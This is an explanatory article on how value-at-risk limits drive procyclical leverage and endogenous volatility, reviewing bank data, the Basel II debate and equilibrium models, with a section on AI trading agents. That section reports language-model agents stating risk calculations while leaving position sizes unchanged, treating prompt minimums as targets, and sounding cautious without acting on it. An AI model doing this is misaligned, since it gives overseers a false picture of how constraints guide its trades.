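# Value-at-risk limits and AI trading agents: can volatility estimates from recent data cause leverage cycles and chaos?

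## What does a value-at-risk limit make a trader do?

A value-at-risk limit caps how much a trader may borrow, and the cap rises when prices have been calm lately and falls when they have been turbulent. Banks have worked under such limits since the 1990s, and firms that use AI programs to trade can apply the same limits to them. If enough traders follow these limits at once, can their own buying and selling create the turbulence that the limits measure?

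Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a set period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of 10 million dollars should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more. The usual limit is that VaR must not exceed equity, which is the trader's assets minus debts. Leverage is total assets divided by equity, so a trader who holds 100 dollars of securities and owes 90 dollars has leverage of 10. A regulator, a lender or the firm's own risk department may impose the limit. Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, treat all three cases as a ceiling on leverage that varies with risk.

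### From the limit to a target leverage

Volatility, written σ, is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Then the loss that a trader exceeds 1% of the time is 2.33 standard deviations per unit of assets. Write z for that multiple, A for assets and E for equity. The limit is

$$z\,\sigma A \le E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{E} \le \frac{1}{z\,\sigma}.$$

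The right-hand side is both the ceiling on leverage and the target, because each extra unit of borrowing raises the return on equity as long as the assets earn more than the interest on the debt. In *When panic makes you blind*, Mazzarisi, Lillo and Marmi (2018) treat this as a maximisation problem for a bank and find that the best leverage is the highest the limit allows. Real banks stay somewhat below the limit. Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) acknowledge this in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, but say their results require only that the gap respond to perceived risk in a definite way.

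With daily volatility of 1% and a 99% limit, target leverage is 1/(2.33 × 0.01), or about 43, so equity of 10 supports assets of about 429. If volatility doubles to 2%, the same equity supports about 215, and the trader has to sell half the portfolio, even without having lost any money.

Leverage of 43 is high partly because the VaR period is only one day. Over ten days, if each day's return is independent of the last, volatility is about 3.2 times as large and the target drops to roughly 14. Assuming a normal distribution also raises the target, because large losses are more common in real markets than that distribution implies. Aymanns and Farmer work out the worst case among symmetric distributions with finite variance, where z is about 7 instead of 2.33 and leverage is about a third as high. Leverage is still inversely proportional to volatility, so a doubling of volatility still halves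 the portfolio. The same is true under a limit on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR threshold, which is used in preference to VaR in newer bank rules. Aymanns and Farmer point out that expected shortfall rises and falls with volatility in the same way as VaR.

Nobody observes volatility directly, so the trader has to estimate it, nearly always from past returns. The convention comes from RiskMetrics, a method that the bank J.P. Morgan published in 1994. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* reduces it to two assumptions, normally distributed returns and volatility estimated by an exponentially weighted moving average. In such an average, each new estimate of the variance (volatility squared) mixes the old estimate with the latest squared return:

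$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \omega\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}} + (1-\omega)\,r^2.$$

The memory parameter ω lies between 0 and 1. The estimate barely changes from day to day when ω is near 1, and depends almost entirely on the last return when ω is near 0. If the old estimate is 1% and the market then moves 3% in a day, an ω of 0.97 raises the estimate to 1.11% and lowers target leverage from 43 to about 39. An ω of 0.5 raises the estimate to 2.24% and lowers the target to about 19. Because the formula squares the return, a 3% rise has the same effect as a 3% fall.

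A value of ω is hard to interpret without its time step. Mazzarisi and colleagues calculate that an ω of 0.97 per day gives an effective memory of about 33 days, which is equivalent to an ω of only about 0.4 for a bank that revises its risk estimates monthly. A memory that seems long to a daily trader can therefore be short for decisions made monthly.

### Three traders and one price change

*Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2007) explains the effect of leverage targets with a simple balance sheet. Assets are 100, debt is 90 and equity is 10, so leverage is 10. If prices rise by 1%, assets rise to 101 and equity to 11 while debt stays the same, so leverage falls to 9.18.

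A household with a mortgage lets its leverage fall when its house gains value and rise when the house loses value. A trader who wants to keep leverage at 10 must trade when prices change. If its assets rise from 100 to 101, its equity rises from 10 to 11, so it borrows 9 and buys securities worth 9 to bring its assets to 110. If prices fall, it must sell. Adrian and Shin call these demand and supply curves perverse because the trader buys when prices rise and sells when they fall.

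A trader under a VaR limit does the same, but more strongly. A quiet rise in prices usually lowers the volatility estimate, which raises the leverage target. Suppose the target goes from 10 to 10.5 after the rise, which requires estimated volatility to drop by about a twentieth, and from 10 to 9.5 after a fall.

| Trader | Prices rise 1% (assets 101, equity 11) | Prices fall 1% (assets 99, equity 9) |
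|---|---|---|
| Never rebalances | No trade; leverage drifts to 9.2 | No trade; leverage drifts to 11 |
| Constant leverage of 10 | Buys 9 | Sells 9 |
| VaR limit (target 10.5 or 9.5) | Buys 14.5 | Sells 13.5 |

The size of that last effect depends on volatility falling when prices rise and rising when prices fall. Aymanns and colleagues cite empirical studies dating back to 1976 that find this pattern in stock markets. They call a rule procyclical if it lowers target leverage when volatility rises, and countercyclical if it does the reverse. A VaR limit is procyclical by construction. Adrian and Shin found procyclical leverage among the big Wall Street dealers.

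The trader who never rebalances is a benchmark, but never rebalancing is an imprudent strategy. Aymanns and Farmer note that the leverage of such a bank would wander at random until it grew large enough to bankrupt the bank. Some rule for cutting back is sensible for anyone who borrows, but the problem is how large the cuts get. Mazzarisi and colleagues show that a trader with a fixed leverage target λ responds to a return r on assets A with a trade of (λ − 1) × A × r. At leverage of 10, a 1% move on assets of 100 produces the trade of 9 shown in the table. At leverage of 43, a 1% fall on assets of 429 wipes out more than two fifths of the equity and requires sales of about 180, before the volatility estimate has changed.

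### When the trades move the price

So far we have assumed that trades do not affect the price. This is reasonable for one trader in a deep market, but not when sales are large or many traders sell together, because large sales push the price down. This effect, called price impact, creates a feedback loop in which the volatility estimate sets the limit, the limit forces a trade, the trade moves the price, and the new price goes into the next estimate.

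Mazzarisi and colleagues put this in one line. For a single asset, the return in each round of trading is

$$r_s = \varepsilon_s + \frac{\lambda - 1}{\gamma}\, r_{s-1}.$$

The first term is outside news. The second is the effect of the previous price move, which makes the traders rebalance, and γ measures how easily the market absorbs their orders. The simulations use a generous γ of 100, at which the price would fall only 1% if the traders sold everything they owned. Even so, at leverage of 43, each price move causes another 0.42 times as large. A 1% fall on bad news leads to a further fall of 0.42%, then 0.18%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%.

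Economists call the extra movement endogenous volatility, meaning price movement that comes from traders' reactions rather than outside news. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe equilibrium risk as a fixed point, where the risk traders perceive leads them to trade in a way that produces exactly that risk.

Suppose outside news alone would give daily volatility of 1%. Traders rebalance continuously through the day, and each evening they reset the 99% limit using only that day's volatility. They start by assuming 1% volatility, so they take leverage of 43. Their rebalancing amplifies price moves and raises the day's actual volatility to 1.72%. That evening the leverage limit drops to 25, and they sell. With lower leverage, their rebalancing amplifies price moves less, so the next day's volatility is 1.31% and the limit rises to 33. The swings shrink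 from there and settle at leverage of about 30 and volatility of about 1.4%. With quieter news or a thinner market, the swings in this example would grow instead.

Even when the market settles, volatility stays two fifths higher than news alone would make it, although the traders' estimates of it are correct and each trader obeys the limit.

The strength of this loop depends on the bank's size and on the investors who must take the other side of its trades. In the model of Aymanns and colleagues, a bank with negligible equity has no effect on the price, so its risk management is simply prudent. When they make the bank large, its selling deepens any fall that other investors start. Their model also has a fund that does not borrow and that leans toward buying when the price is below a fixed fundamental value. Much of what happens in such models depends on the balance between that fund's trades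 and the bank's.

### Two ways of being myopic

Writers on this subject call traders myopic in two senses, and it is easy to slide between them.

Mazzarisi and colleagues use "myopic" to describe traders with short memory, whose ω is small and whose risk estimates rely on very recent prices. In turbulent times a trader may reasonably prefer such an estimate, because a longer window gives a statistically better estimate but a less current one.

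In the other sense, the trader ignores price impact. Aymanns and Farmer describe a risk manager who does not consider how her own institution and others like it affect prices. Because volatility tends to persist, it is individually rational for her to cut leverage when recent volatility is high, so she adopts a procyclical rule even without a regulator requiring it. Aymanns and colleagues use "myopic expectations" for a bank's related habit of planning trades as if they would go through at the last price.

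Using a short data window and ignoring one's own price impact are independent forms of myopia. A trader with ten years of data may still assume that its orders don't affect prices, and a trader who looks only at yesterday could in principle forecast its own price impact perfectly. The two problems also need different remedies, since a longer window doesn't make a trader account for its price impact. The traders in the worked example above were myopic in both ways.

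### Where an AI agent's limit sits

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a learned model to choose trades, without a person approving each one. The model may be a reinforcement-learning policy, trained by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, or a language model that reads market data and issues orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides such a system into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) describes a similar system with execution and control in a separate layer, and expects most agents in the near term to run under supervision and within constraints.

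A bank's value-at-risk limit takes one form, but an AI agent's can be stated in its prompt, built into its training reward, or enforced by a check outside the model. Whether the target-leverage formula describes the agent at all depends on which of these is used.

The prompt is the weakest of these places. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two fleets of language-model agents in cryptocurrency markets. The second fleet traded mostly with paper money, and its 6,400 closed positions were sorted into six bands by market volatility over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5.0 in every band, although the wildest band was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. A trader under a VaR limit would have cut leverage by the same factor. Leverage did change with a risk slider that users set in advance. These leverage figures are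 for single positions, and typical exposure was only about a tenth of the account's equity.

The designers then added a written requirement that the model calculate and state how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position by force. Agents complied in 45% of entries but chose the same position sizes, and those that complied suffered forced closures more often, 5.8% of the time against 1.2%. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), the prompt set a minimum share of turns in which the agent should only watch, with lower minimums for more active settings. The model treated the minimums as targets, and agents on the most active setting traded less than those one and two steps below. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) argues more generally that feedback with no real content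 can make an agent sound more careful about risk, so careful language is poor evidence that the constraint is guiding the decision.

A limit in the training reward penalizes risk but leaves the agent free to take it. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) adds a penalty for the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, to the objective of a stock-trading agent. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) uses separate penalties, weighted 2.00 for forced liquidation, 0.10 for attempting a forbidden trade and 0.05 for using too much margin. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest of the three to a VaR limit, because its penalty at each step depends on the losses that a fitted model predicts from current conditions. The penalty no longer applies after training,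 so the agent keeps only the reaction to volatility that it learned. That reaction could be steeper than 1/(zσ), flatter, or absent in conditions the training data lacked.

That leaves the check outside the model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of safeguards in options-trading agents, sets the standard that a control must apply to every order and that the agent must be unable to clear it. Examples are a cap on size or loss, or a human confirmation. The study also documents a system that has risk controls in its code but never calls them when it validates an option order. Engineers increasingly favour putting the check outside the model. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix for their fleet belongs at the point where orders go out, and *LiveOption* (2026) recommends that a module there verify portfolio VaR before any trade goes through.

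Outside checks differ, though. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets with five hard constraints: three caps on exposure, a stop-loss that closes losing positions, and a halt on new positions after a large drawdown. None of them uses a volatility estimate, so calm markets do not loosen them, but the stop-loss still sells after prices fall. A VaR check does loosen in calm markets, and its effect in turbulent ones depends on whether the software can close positions or only refuse orders. If it only refuses orders, an agent with assets of 429 and a new limit of 215 can buy nothing more but can keep what it has. The excess 214 is sold only if the system closes positions automatically or the agent has a reason to get back under the limit.

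## Do real financial institutions behave this way?

The big Wall Street securities dealers behaved roughly this way from about 1990 to 2012. Commercial banks did so to a much smaller degree, and households did not. Economists still disagree about whether leverage in the financial system rises in booms or in busts. Much of the disagreement arises because they examine different institutions' balance sheets and value equity in different ways.

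### Who borrows more when assets grow

When assets grow, leverage should fall for an owner who never rebalances, stay the same for a trader with a fixed leverage target, and rise for a trader under a VaR limit. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin tested this using the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts of what each sector of the US economy owned and owed from 1963 to 2006. Household leverage fell when household assets grew, and nonfinancial companies showed the same pattern more weakly. Commercial banks' leverage hardly changed as they grew and shrank, as if they were aiming at a fixed ratio. Leverage rose strongly with assets only for securities brokers and dealers.

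Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, found that between 1990 and 2012, when the dealer sector's assets grew by a dollar in a quarter, its debt grew by almost exactly a dollar and its equity hardly changed. The dealers adjusted mainly through repos. In a repo, the dealer sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price on a set date, which amounts to a short-term loan with the security as collateral. Because these loans are short, a dealer can shrink by not renewing them, and its lenders can force it to shrink by refusing to renew.

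In the last quarter of 1998, after Russia had defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had nearly collapsed, assets and leverage fell together at most of the large investment banks, with especially sharp falls at Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch.

If dealers' borrowing moves prices, it should also help to predict market volatility. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin tested this with weekly data from January 1990 to April 2008 on the repos of primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve. They used the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares calculated from option prices. The VIX tended to fall after a week in which repos had grown. The link was statistically significant but modest. Adding repo growth to the regression raised the share of the variation in VIX changes that it explained from 4.9% to 9.0%.

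But the VIX combines a forecast of volatility with a premium investors pay for protection against it. When Adrian and Shin separated the two, repo growth predicted the premium but had no detectable effect on the actual volatility of shares. The feedback loop depends on actual price movements, so the VIX result supports only the weaker claim that dealers' borrowing affects the price of protection against volatility.

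### Leverage against reported VaR

To bring in VaR, the 2014 paper used the figures that eight firms had disclosed since 2001. Five were investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) and three were commercial banks with large trading operations (JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America). Adrian and Shin divided each firm's VaR by its total assets to get unit VaR, the VaR per dollar of assets, which corresponds to zσ in the target-leverage formula. If a bank keeps VaR at a fixed share of equity, its leverage must be inversely proportional to unit VaR.

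Unit VaR was stable from 2001 to the beginning of 2007, then rose by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations during the crisis. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, leverage fell by more than five of its own pre-crisis standard deviations while the ratio of VaR to equity barely changed, which is how a firm under a VaR limit would behave.

The relation is tighter for the five investment banks alone. An earlier draft, *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2008, revised 2012), covered only those banks.

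| Correlation with quarterly growth in leverage | Five investment banks (2012 draft) | Same five plus three commercial banks (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in unit VaR | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| Change in implied volatility of the banks' shares (lagged) | −0.55 | −0.31 |
| Growth in the ratio of VaR to equity | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Leverage also responds less to measured risk than the formula predicts. Under a strict VaR rule, a regression of the logarithm of leverage on the logarithm of unit VaR should give a coefficient of −1. For the five investment banks, the 2014 estimates ran from −0.38 to −0.48, so leverage fell by only about a quarter when unit VaR doubled. The coefficient was close to −1 in the crisis quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. In *Liquidity and Leverage*, with data only up to early 2008, Adrian and Shin had rejected the idea that banks hold VaR at a constant share of equity.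 They found that the share rose with leverage, and interpreted this as a growing appetite for risk on top of the effect of lower measured risk.

Part of the negative relation is arithmetic, because total assets are the numerator of leverage and the denominator of unit VaR. Suppose a dealer with assets of 100 and equity of 4 adds 10 of very safe loans that leave its VaR unchanged. Leverage rises from 25 to 27.5 and unit VaR falls by about a tenth, which gives a coefficient of −1 even though no VaR limit influenced the dealer.

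Disclosed VaR is also far too small for equity to limit it directly. Adrian and Shin report that the five investment banks had average trading VaR of 48 million dollars and average equity of 13 billion, so a rule that VaR must not exceed equity would not have constrained any of them. The rule can hold only if banks keep equity at a large, fixed multiple of disclosed VaR. Adrian and Shin attribute this to banks holding capital against a much rarer loss, at a confidence level high enough to earn a credit rating of A or AA.

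Because VaR is estimated from past data, unit VaR did not peak until June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by options on the banks' shares. Leverage had already collapsed by the end of 2008, so something that reacted faster than the published VaR probably drove part of the cut. The banks' lenders are an obvious candidate.

### Why a lender would fix the chance of default

In the 2014 paper's model, lenders do set the limit. A bank with fixed equity borrows through repos from uninsured creditors, then chooses between two kinds of security. The good kind earns a positive return on average, while the bad kind loses money on average but has more widely spread payoffs, so it offers a better chance of a very large gain. The bank keeps the gain if the gamble succeeds, but the creditors bear any loss beyond the bank's equity. In effect the creditors have given the bank a put option,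 a right to hand over the assets in place of full repayment, and this option is worth more when the assets are riskier.

Write d for the repayment that the bank promises per dollar of assets, Δπ(d) for the extra option value it gains by choosing the bad security, and r_H − r_L for the average return it gives up. The bank chooses the good security as long as

$$\Delta\pi(d) \le r_H - r_L.$$

The temptation on the left side grows with debt, so lenders let d rise only until the two sides are equal. Beyond that point, the bank would gamble with their money. This limit sets the haircut, the share of each purchase that the bank must fund with its own money, and therefore the bank's leverage. The bank borrows up to the limit because every extra dollar of assets adds to its expected profit.

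Adrian and Shin use extreme value theory to model changes in economic conditions. They assume that the payoffs of both securities follow generalized extreme value distributions, and they use a parameter θ to shift both distributions up in a boom and down in a bust. This family of distributions comes from the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must belong to the family. The central limit theorem is the analogous result for sums.

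With that assumption, θ drops out of r_H − r_L and affects Δπ only through the bank's probability of default. The two sides can stay equal only if that probability doesn't change. So in a bust, the lenders cut the bank's leverage by just enough to keep its probability of default the same, as a VaR rule would.

The theorem makes this assumption plausible without proving it, because the value of a portfolio is a sum and not a maximum. A more serious gap, for present purposes, is that θ shifts average payoffs, whereas the usual VaR limit responds to volatility. In the one case that Adrian and Shin solve completely, the probability of default is

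$$\alpha = \frac{k/\sigma}{e^{k/\sigma}-1},$$

where k is the shortfall in the bad security's average payoff and σ is the spread of payoffs. A boom or bust leaves α alone, but a change in σ does not. If k is five times σ, α is 3.4%. If σ then doubles while k stays the same, α rises to about 22%. Lenders in this model would hold the chance of default constant through a jump in volatility only if the bad security became worse in the same proportion.

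Adrian and Shin offer the model as one possible foundation for the rule. They add that a rule can solve a problem between one bank and its lender and still do harm when many banks adopt it.

### Book equity or market equity

Many standard models predict the opposite behaviour. An investor with logarithmic utility, a common assumption in finance, borrows more when risky assets offer a high premium, as they do in a bust. He, Kelly and Manela (2017), in *Intermediary asset pricing*, found this countercyclical pattern among primary dealers. They valued equity at the stock-market price of each dealer's parent company and tracked the group's ratio of equity to assets from 1970 to 2012. The ratio fell in recessions and was lowest in the 2008 crisis. Leverage is the reciprocal of that ratio, so by this measure it peaked in the crisis, whereas Adrian and Shin found that it collapsed.

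Both measures can be right about the same bank, because its book leverage can fall while its leverage at market value rises. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, debt of 960 and book equity of 40, and its shares are worth 80 in total. Its book leverage is 1,000/40, or 25, and its leverage at market value is (960 + 80)/80, or 13. In a crisis it sells assets of 200 and uses the money to repay debt, which lowers its book leverage to 800/40, or 20. If the value of its shares meanwhile falls to 30, its leverage at market value doubles to (760 + 30)/30, or about 26.

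Adrian and Shin found this reversal in their eight firms, where leverage rose with size on book values and fell with size on market values. They argue that book leverage is the right measure for studying how much a bank lends, because the share price also reflects future fees and other income that has little to do with the present portfolio. Book leverage is also the better measure for forced selling, since the bank in the example did sell 200 of assets. But book values can be out of date, and a bank that is slow to mark down illiquid assets reports more equity, and so less leverage, than it has.

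He and colleagues attribute the clash to the choice of firms. They do not accept accounting as the explanation, because book and market leverage moved together among their dealers. The Federal Reserve's accounts cover stand-alone dealers and the dealer subsidiaries of larger groups, while He and colleagues studied whole groups. A dealer that belongs to JPMorgan can lose heavily on trading and receive capital from its parent, and bad mortgages elsewhere in the group can leave a healthy dealer arm short of capital. On this view, a dealer's own leverage may be a poor guide to how much risk it can bear.

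The two camps have also compared how well their measures explain investment returns. Adrian, Moench and Shin, in *Dynamic Leverage Asset Pricing*, report that low returns follow high dealer book leverage. They find the opposite sign for measures based on market equity, but that result does not hold once common risk factors are included. Zhiguo He and colleagues tested an earlier factor that Adrian and two other co-authors had built from dealers' book leverage. It explained returns on shares and government bonds well, but was not significant when seven asset classes were tested together. Neither result shows whether a rise in VaR makes a dealer sell.

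Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, used more recent data on the whole sector, combining US finance companies, dealers and deposit-taking institutions from 1981 to 2022 and removing the long-run trends. Leverage rose with assets (a quarterly correlation of 0.58) and weakly with GDP (0.24). It was most strongly correlated with equity (−0.77), which fluctuated more than assets did. So the sticky equity that Adrian and Shin found among dealers does not hold for the whole sector. In the 2008 crisis, equity dropped sharply at the start, then recovered as banks raised capital, and leverage fell as equity recovered. A bank can lower its leverage by issuing shares without selling any securities, so falling leverage alone is weak evidence of forced selling.

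In Samiri's model, a binding VaR limit can itself also produce countercyclical leverage, which rises in a downturn. If a shock destroys much of a bank's equity but has only a moderate effect on expected defaults and the demand for loans, the bank can raise its leverage and still meet the limit. If the shock mainly raises expected defaults, leverage falls.

### The quarrel over Basel II

Economists were arguing about the effects of VaR rules before most of these data existed. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, was consulting on Basel II, a set of capital rules that gave banks' own risk models a much larger role. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) urged the committee to reconsider.

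Their main objection was that banks' models treat risk like the weather, which does not react to forecasts. In calm times, traders differ enough for their actions to cancel out. In a crisis, traders with similar models sell the same assets together, and data from the calm period are no longer a guide to risk. VaR rules worsen the problem by making traders more alike. A hedge fund willing to take risks would normally buy when cautious banks have to sell, but a VaR limit can prevent it, and in simulated markets this makes prices fall further.

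Daníelsson and colleagues also doubted the accuracy of VaR measurements. Forecasts from common models could differ by a factor of five, and they were almost as volatile as the returns. Ten years of data gave more precise forecasts than one year, but in practice institutions used no more than the one year that regulators required.

Daníelsson and colleagues' historical examples give weaker support to the case against VaR. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, as traders who had borrowed yen to buy dollars all closed their positions at once. In the crash of 1987, many institutions followed portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fall, and tried to sell at the same time. Both cases show the danger of many traders following the same strategy. But Daníelsson and colleagues trace the yen episode to stop-loss orders and option hedges, and nobody was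 using the term VaR in 1987.

In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), Jorion disputes the claim that VaR rules worsened the turmoil of 1998, the first year banks could use their own VaR models to calculate capital charges. He cites data on six US commercial banks whose daily trading revenues had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000, which suggests they did not hold the same positions. The capital charges did not apply to investment banks or hedge funds, and the commercial banks held far more capital than the rules required.

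Jorion's best argument is that the capital charge moved too slowly to force anyone to sell. The charge was the larger of the previous day's VaR and at least three times the average VaR of the last 60 trading days. After a period of steady VaR, the previous day's figure therefore sets the charge only if VaR more than triples in a day. The rules also required at least a year of data, with an average age of at least six months. For a moving-average estimate, that means a daily ω of 0.992 or more. The standard RiskMetrics value of 0.94 did not qualify because it gives an average age of about 17 days. With ω at 0.992, VaR would more than triple in a day only after a price move of about 33 standard deviations. For a fixed holding of US shares in 1998, even the most reactive of the permitted methods that Jorion plotted produced a peak only at the end of November, after the crisis had passed.

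This is convincing about the capital charge but less so about limits in general. An average correlation over 27 months could hide a few weeks in which everyone sold the same assets, which is what Daníelsson and colleagues feared. Limits could also have played a part at the exempt investment banks, whose balance sheets shrank sharply in late 1998, because the Basel rules did not stop them from basing their risk estimates mainly on recent data. Internal limits had also become common. Jorion later described how VaR had grown from a passive measure of risk into a tool for setting limits, largely because of regulation.

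Jorion's defence also depends on smoothing. He concludes that a stable capital charge should take priority over an accurate daily forecast. A limit with an ω of 0.94, updated every day and enforced at once, lacks that protection, and owners of AI trading agents can choose such a limit if the Basel rules don't apply to them.

The 2007–2008 crisis renewed the debate but did not settle it. An IMF (2008) article defended Basel II as a necessary improvement, but noted the worry that estimated default risk and required capital would both be low in good times. Wood's *Basel II backlash* reported that officials were calling for a review before banks had fully implemented the rules. Because implementation was incomplete, the crisis was a poor test of the rules.

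### From correlation to cause

Simple forced selling also does not explain the early part of that crisis well. Measured risk rose from the summer of 2007, and by early 2008 the VaR per dollar of assets at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers was unusually high. Yet the investment banks had not shrunk as they did in 1998, and leverage had risen at most of them. Adrian and Shin suggest that banks wanted to shrink and could not. The banks had promised credit to off-balance-sheet vehicles that held mortgage securities, and when those vehicles could no longer borrow elsewhere, they had to lend to them or take back their assets. So the banks cut the lending they could, which was to one another. If VaR limits were binding at that point, their effect appeared in the interbank credit market, while the stock market held up relatively well.

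When leverage collapsed in late 2008, the banks' own limits and their lenders' haircuts were both pushing it down, and Lehman failed during the same period. Quarterly averages cannot separate these influences, and the set of firms they cover changes as failed and merged firms drop out.

To show that VaR limits caused a crash, one would need to know each firm's limit on a given day, how close the firm was to it, what it then sold, and how far those sales moved the price. Public filings provide only one set of figures a quarter, which is too infrequent to trace these steps through an event like the dollar's two-day fall against the yen in 1998.

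## What happens to prices if every trader foresees the effect of the limits?

Prices still move more than the news warrants whenever the traders under the limits are short of equity. When those traders have plenty of equity, prices can move less than the news warrants. These results come from models, which show each step from the limit to the sale to the price, as quarterly filings cannot. The cleanest models assume that traders know how volatile prices will be, including the volatility that the limits cause, so bad estimates cannot explain any excess movement that remains.

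### One asset and two kinds of investor

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, solve such a model exactly for a market with one risky asset. Their banks are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected return, so any caution they show must come from the limit. The limit is the familiar one. A bank with equity V that holds D of the asset, at volatility σ, must satisfy

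$$\alpha\,\sigma D \le V,$$

where α sets how strict the limit is and does the job that z did earlier. The asset pays more on average than borrowing costs, so every bank goes to the limit and has leverage of 1/(ασ). Holdings are proportional to equity, so only the banks' total equity matters. A thousand small banks move the price exactly as one large bank would.

The other investors are pension funds, mutual funds and households, which Danielsson and colleagues call value investors. They have a benchmark price in mind, buy when the market price is below it and sell when it is above. News moves the benchmark at random, with a volatility σ₀ that never changes. Write b for the logarithm of the benchmark and δ for the size of this group. Value investors' demand is δ(b − ln P)/σ², so they trade less eagerly when prices are volatile. The banks can hold D only if value investors sell it to them,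 which requires

$$\ln P = b + \frac{D\sigma^2}{\delta}.$$

Suppose good news arrives. The benchmark rises, the price rises with it, and the banks' equity grows. With more equity the banks may hold more, so they buy, which changes the second term and moves the price again. To know how much they may buy, the banks need to know σ, but σ depends on how much they buy. In equilibrium the volatility they assume has to equal the volatility their trading produces. With x = α²δ/V, which measures the size of the value investors relative to the banks, that condition is

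$$\sigma = \sigma_0 + \frac{1}{x}\left(\sigma + V\frac{d\sigma}{dV}\right).$$

The first term is news. In the bracket, the first part is the effect of gains and losses on the banks' equity, and the second is the effect of everyone expecting a different volatility once that equity has changed. The solution is

$$\sigma = \sigma_0\; x\,e^{-x}\,\mathrm{Ei}(x), \qquad \mathrm{Ei}(x)=\int_{-\infty}^{x}\frac{e^{u}}{u}\,du.$$

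Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function that mathematical software can evaluate. The table shows some values of the formula, and its last column assumes that volatility from news alone would allow leverage of 43, as in the earlier example with daily volatility of 1%.

| Banks' total equity, as a multiple of α²δ | Volatility relative to news alone | Target leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 38 |
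| 0.20 | 1.35 | 32 |
| 0.33 | 1.48 | 29 |
| 0.50 | 1.34 | 32 |
| 0.74 | 1.00 | 43 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 62 |

### Why volatility moves when the news does not

Only the banks' equity differs from row to row, while the news stays the same. Their equity changes all the time because they own the risky asset. If they lose two thirds of their equity, going from the last row to the third, volatility more than doubles and leverage falls from 62 to 29. The banks then hold about 84% less of the asset, even though none of them has made a mistake about risk.

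Volatility is highest in the middle of the table, where banks have a moderate amount of equity. Banks with very little equity cannot hold enough to affect the market much, while those with a lot of equity calm it. Danielsson and colleagues explain that a well-capitalised financial sector absorbs risk.

I would put less weight on the calm half of the table than on the turbulent half.

The calm depends on the formula for value investors' demand, which Danielsson and colleagues chose partly because it makes the model solvable. Banks in that region buy after good news, as weaker banks do. But lower volatility makes value investors so willing to sell that the gap between price and benchmark shrinks, and the price rises by less than the news warrants. If value investors' willingness to sell did not depend on volatility, the gap would widen whenever banks bought, and the limit would amplify news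 at every level of equity.

A stricter limit does not reliably calm this market either. Raising α leaves the highest possible volatility at 1.48 times the volatility from news alone, but moves the peak to a higher level of equity. If α suddenly rose by half for the banks in the last row, volatility would double from 0.70 to 1.41 times σ₀, and their leverage would fall to a third of what it was.

Amplification is at most 48%, but the gap between the price and the benchmark can build up over a long boom. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson and colleagues simulated a year and a half of prices twice with the same random news. Without banks, the price rose slowly and then crashed early in the second year. With banks under a VaR limit, it rose much further and crashed harder. With their parameters, the price can reach more than four times the benchmark, and the gap vanishes if the banks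 lose their equity.

These magnitudes are only illustrative, because Danielsson and colleagues calibrated the model roughly, to high-risk shares with volatility of 40% a year. At that volatility, their limit lets a bank hold risky assets worth up to half its equity, so the bank in the simulation doesn't need to borrow.

The same mechanism links the prices of unrelated assets. If banks hold two assets with independent news, a loss on one reduces the banks' equity and makes them sell both. The formula gives a correlation of up to about 0.38 between the two assets' returns, and a negative correlation when banks have ample equity. A trader who relied on the two assets to offset each other would lose that protection as the banks became weak.

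The model probably overstates the amplification because its banks maximise returns only over the next instant, even though they know exactly how volatility depends on their total equity. A bank that planned further ahead might keep some borrowing capacity spare to buy when others had to sell. Danielsson and colleagues call the short horizon stark, but defend it as a reflection of the same frictions that lead banks to use VaR limits.

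### What limits do compared with no limits

In that model, σ₀ is the volatility of a market with no banks. A better test of the limit's effect is to compare the same traders with and without it. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) made that comparison by simulation. With the limit, prices were lower on average, liquidity was lower and volatility was higher, and the differences were largest in crises. An earlier version, *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders* (2001), also reports deeper and longer price troughs. The traders in these simulations learned about risk from past prices, so they did not have correct expectations.

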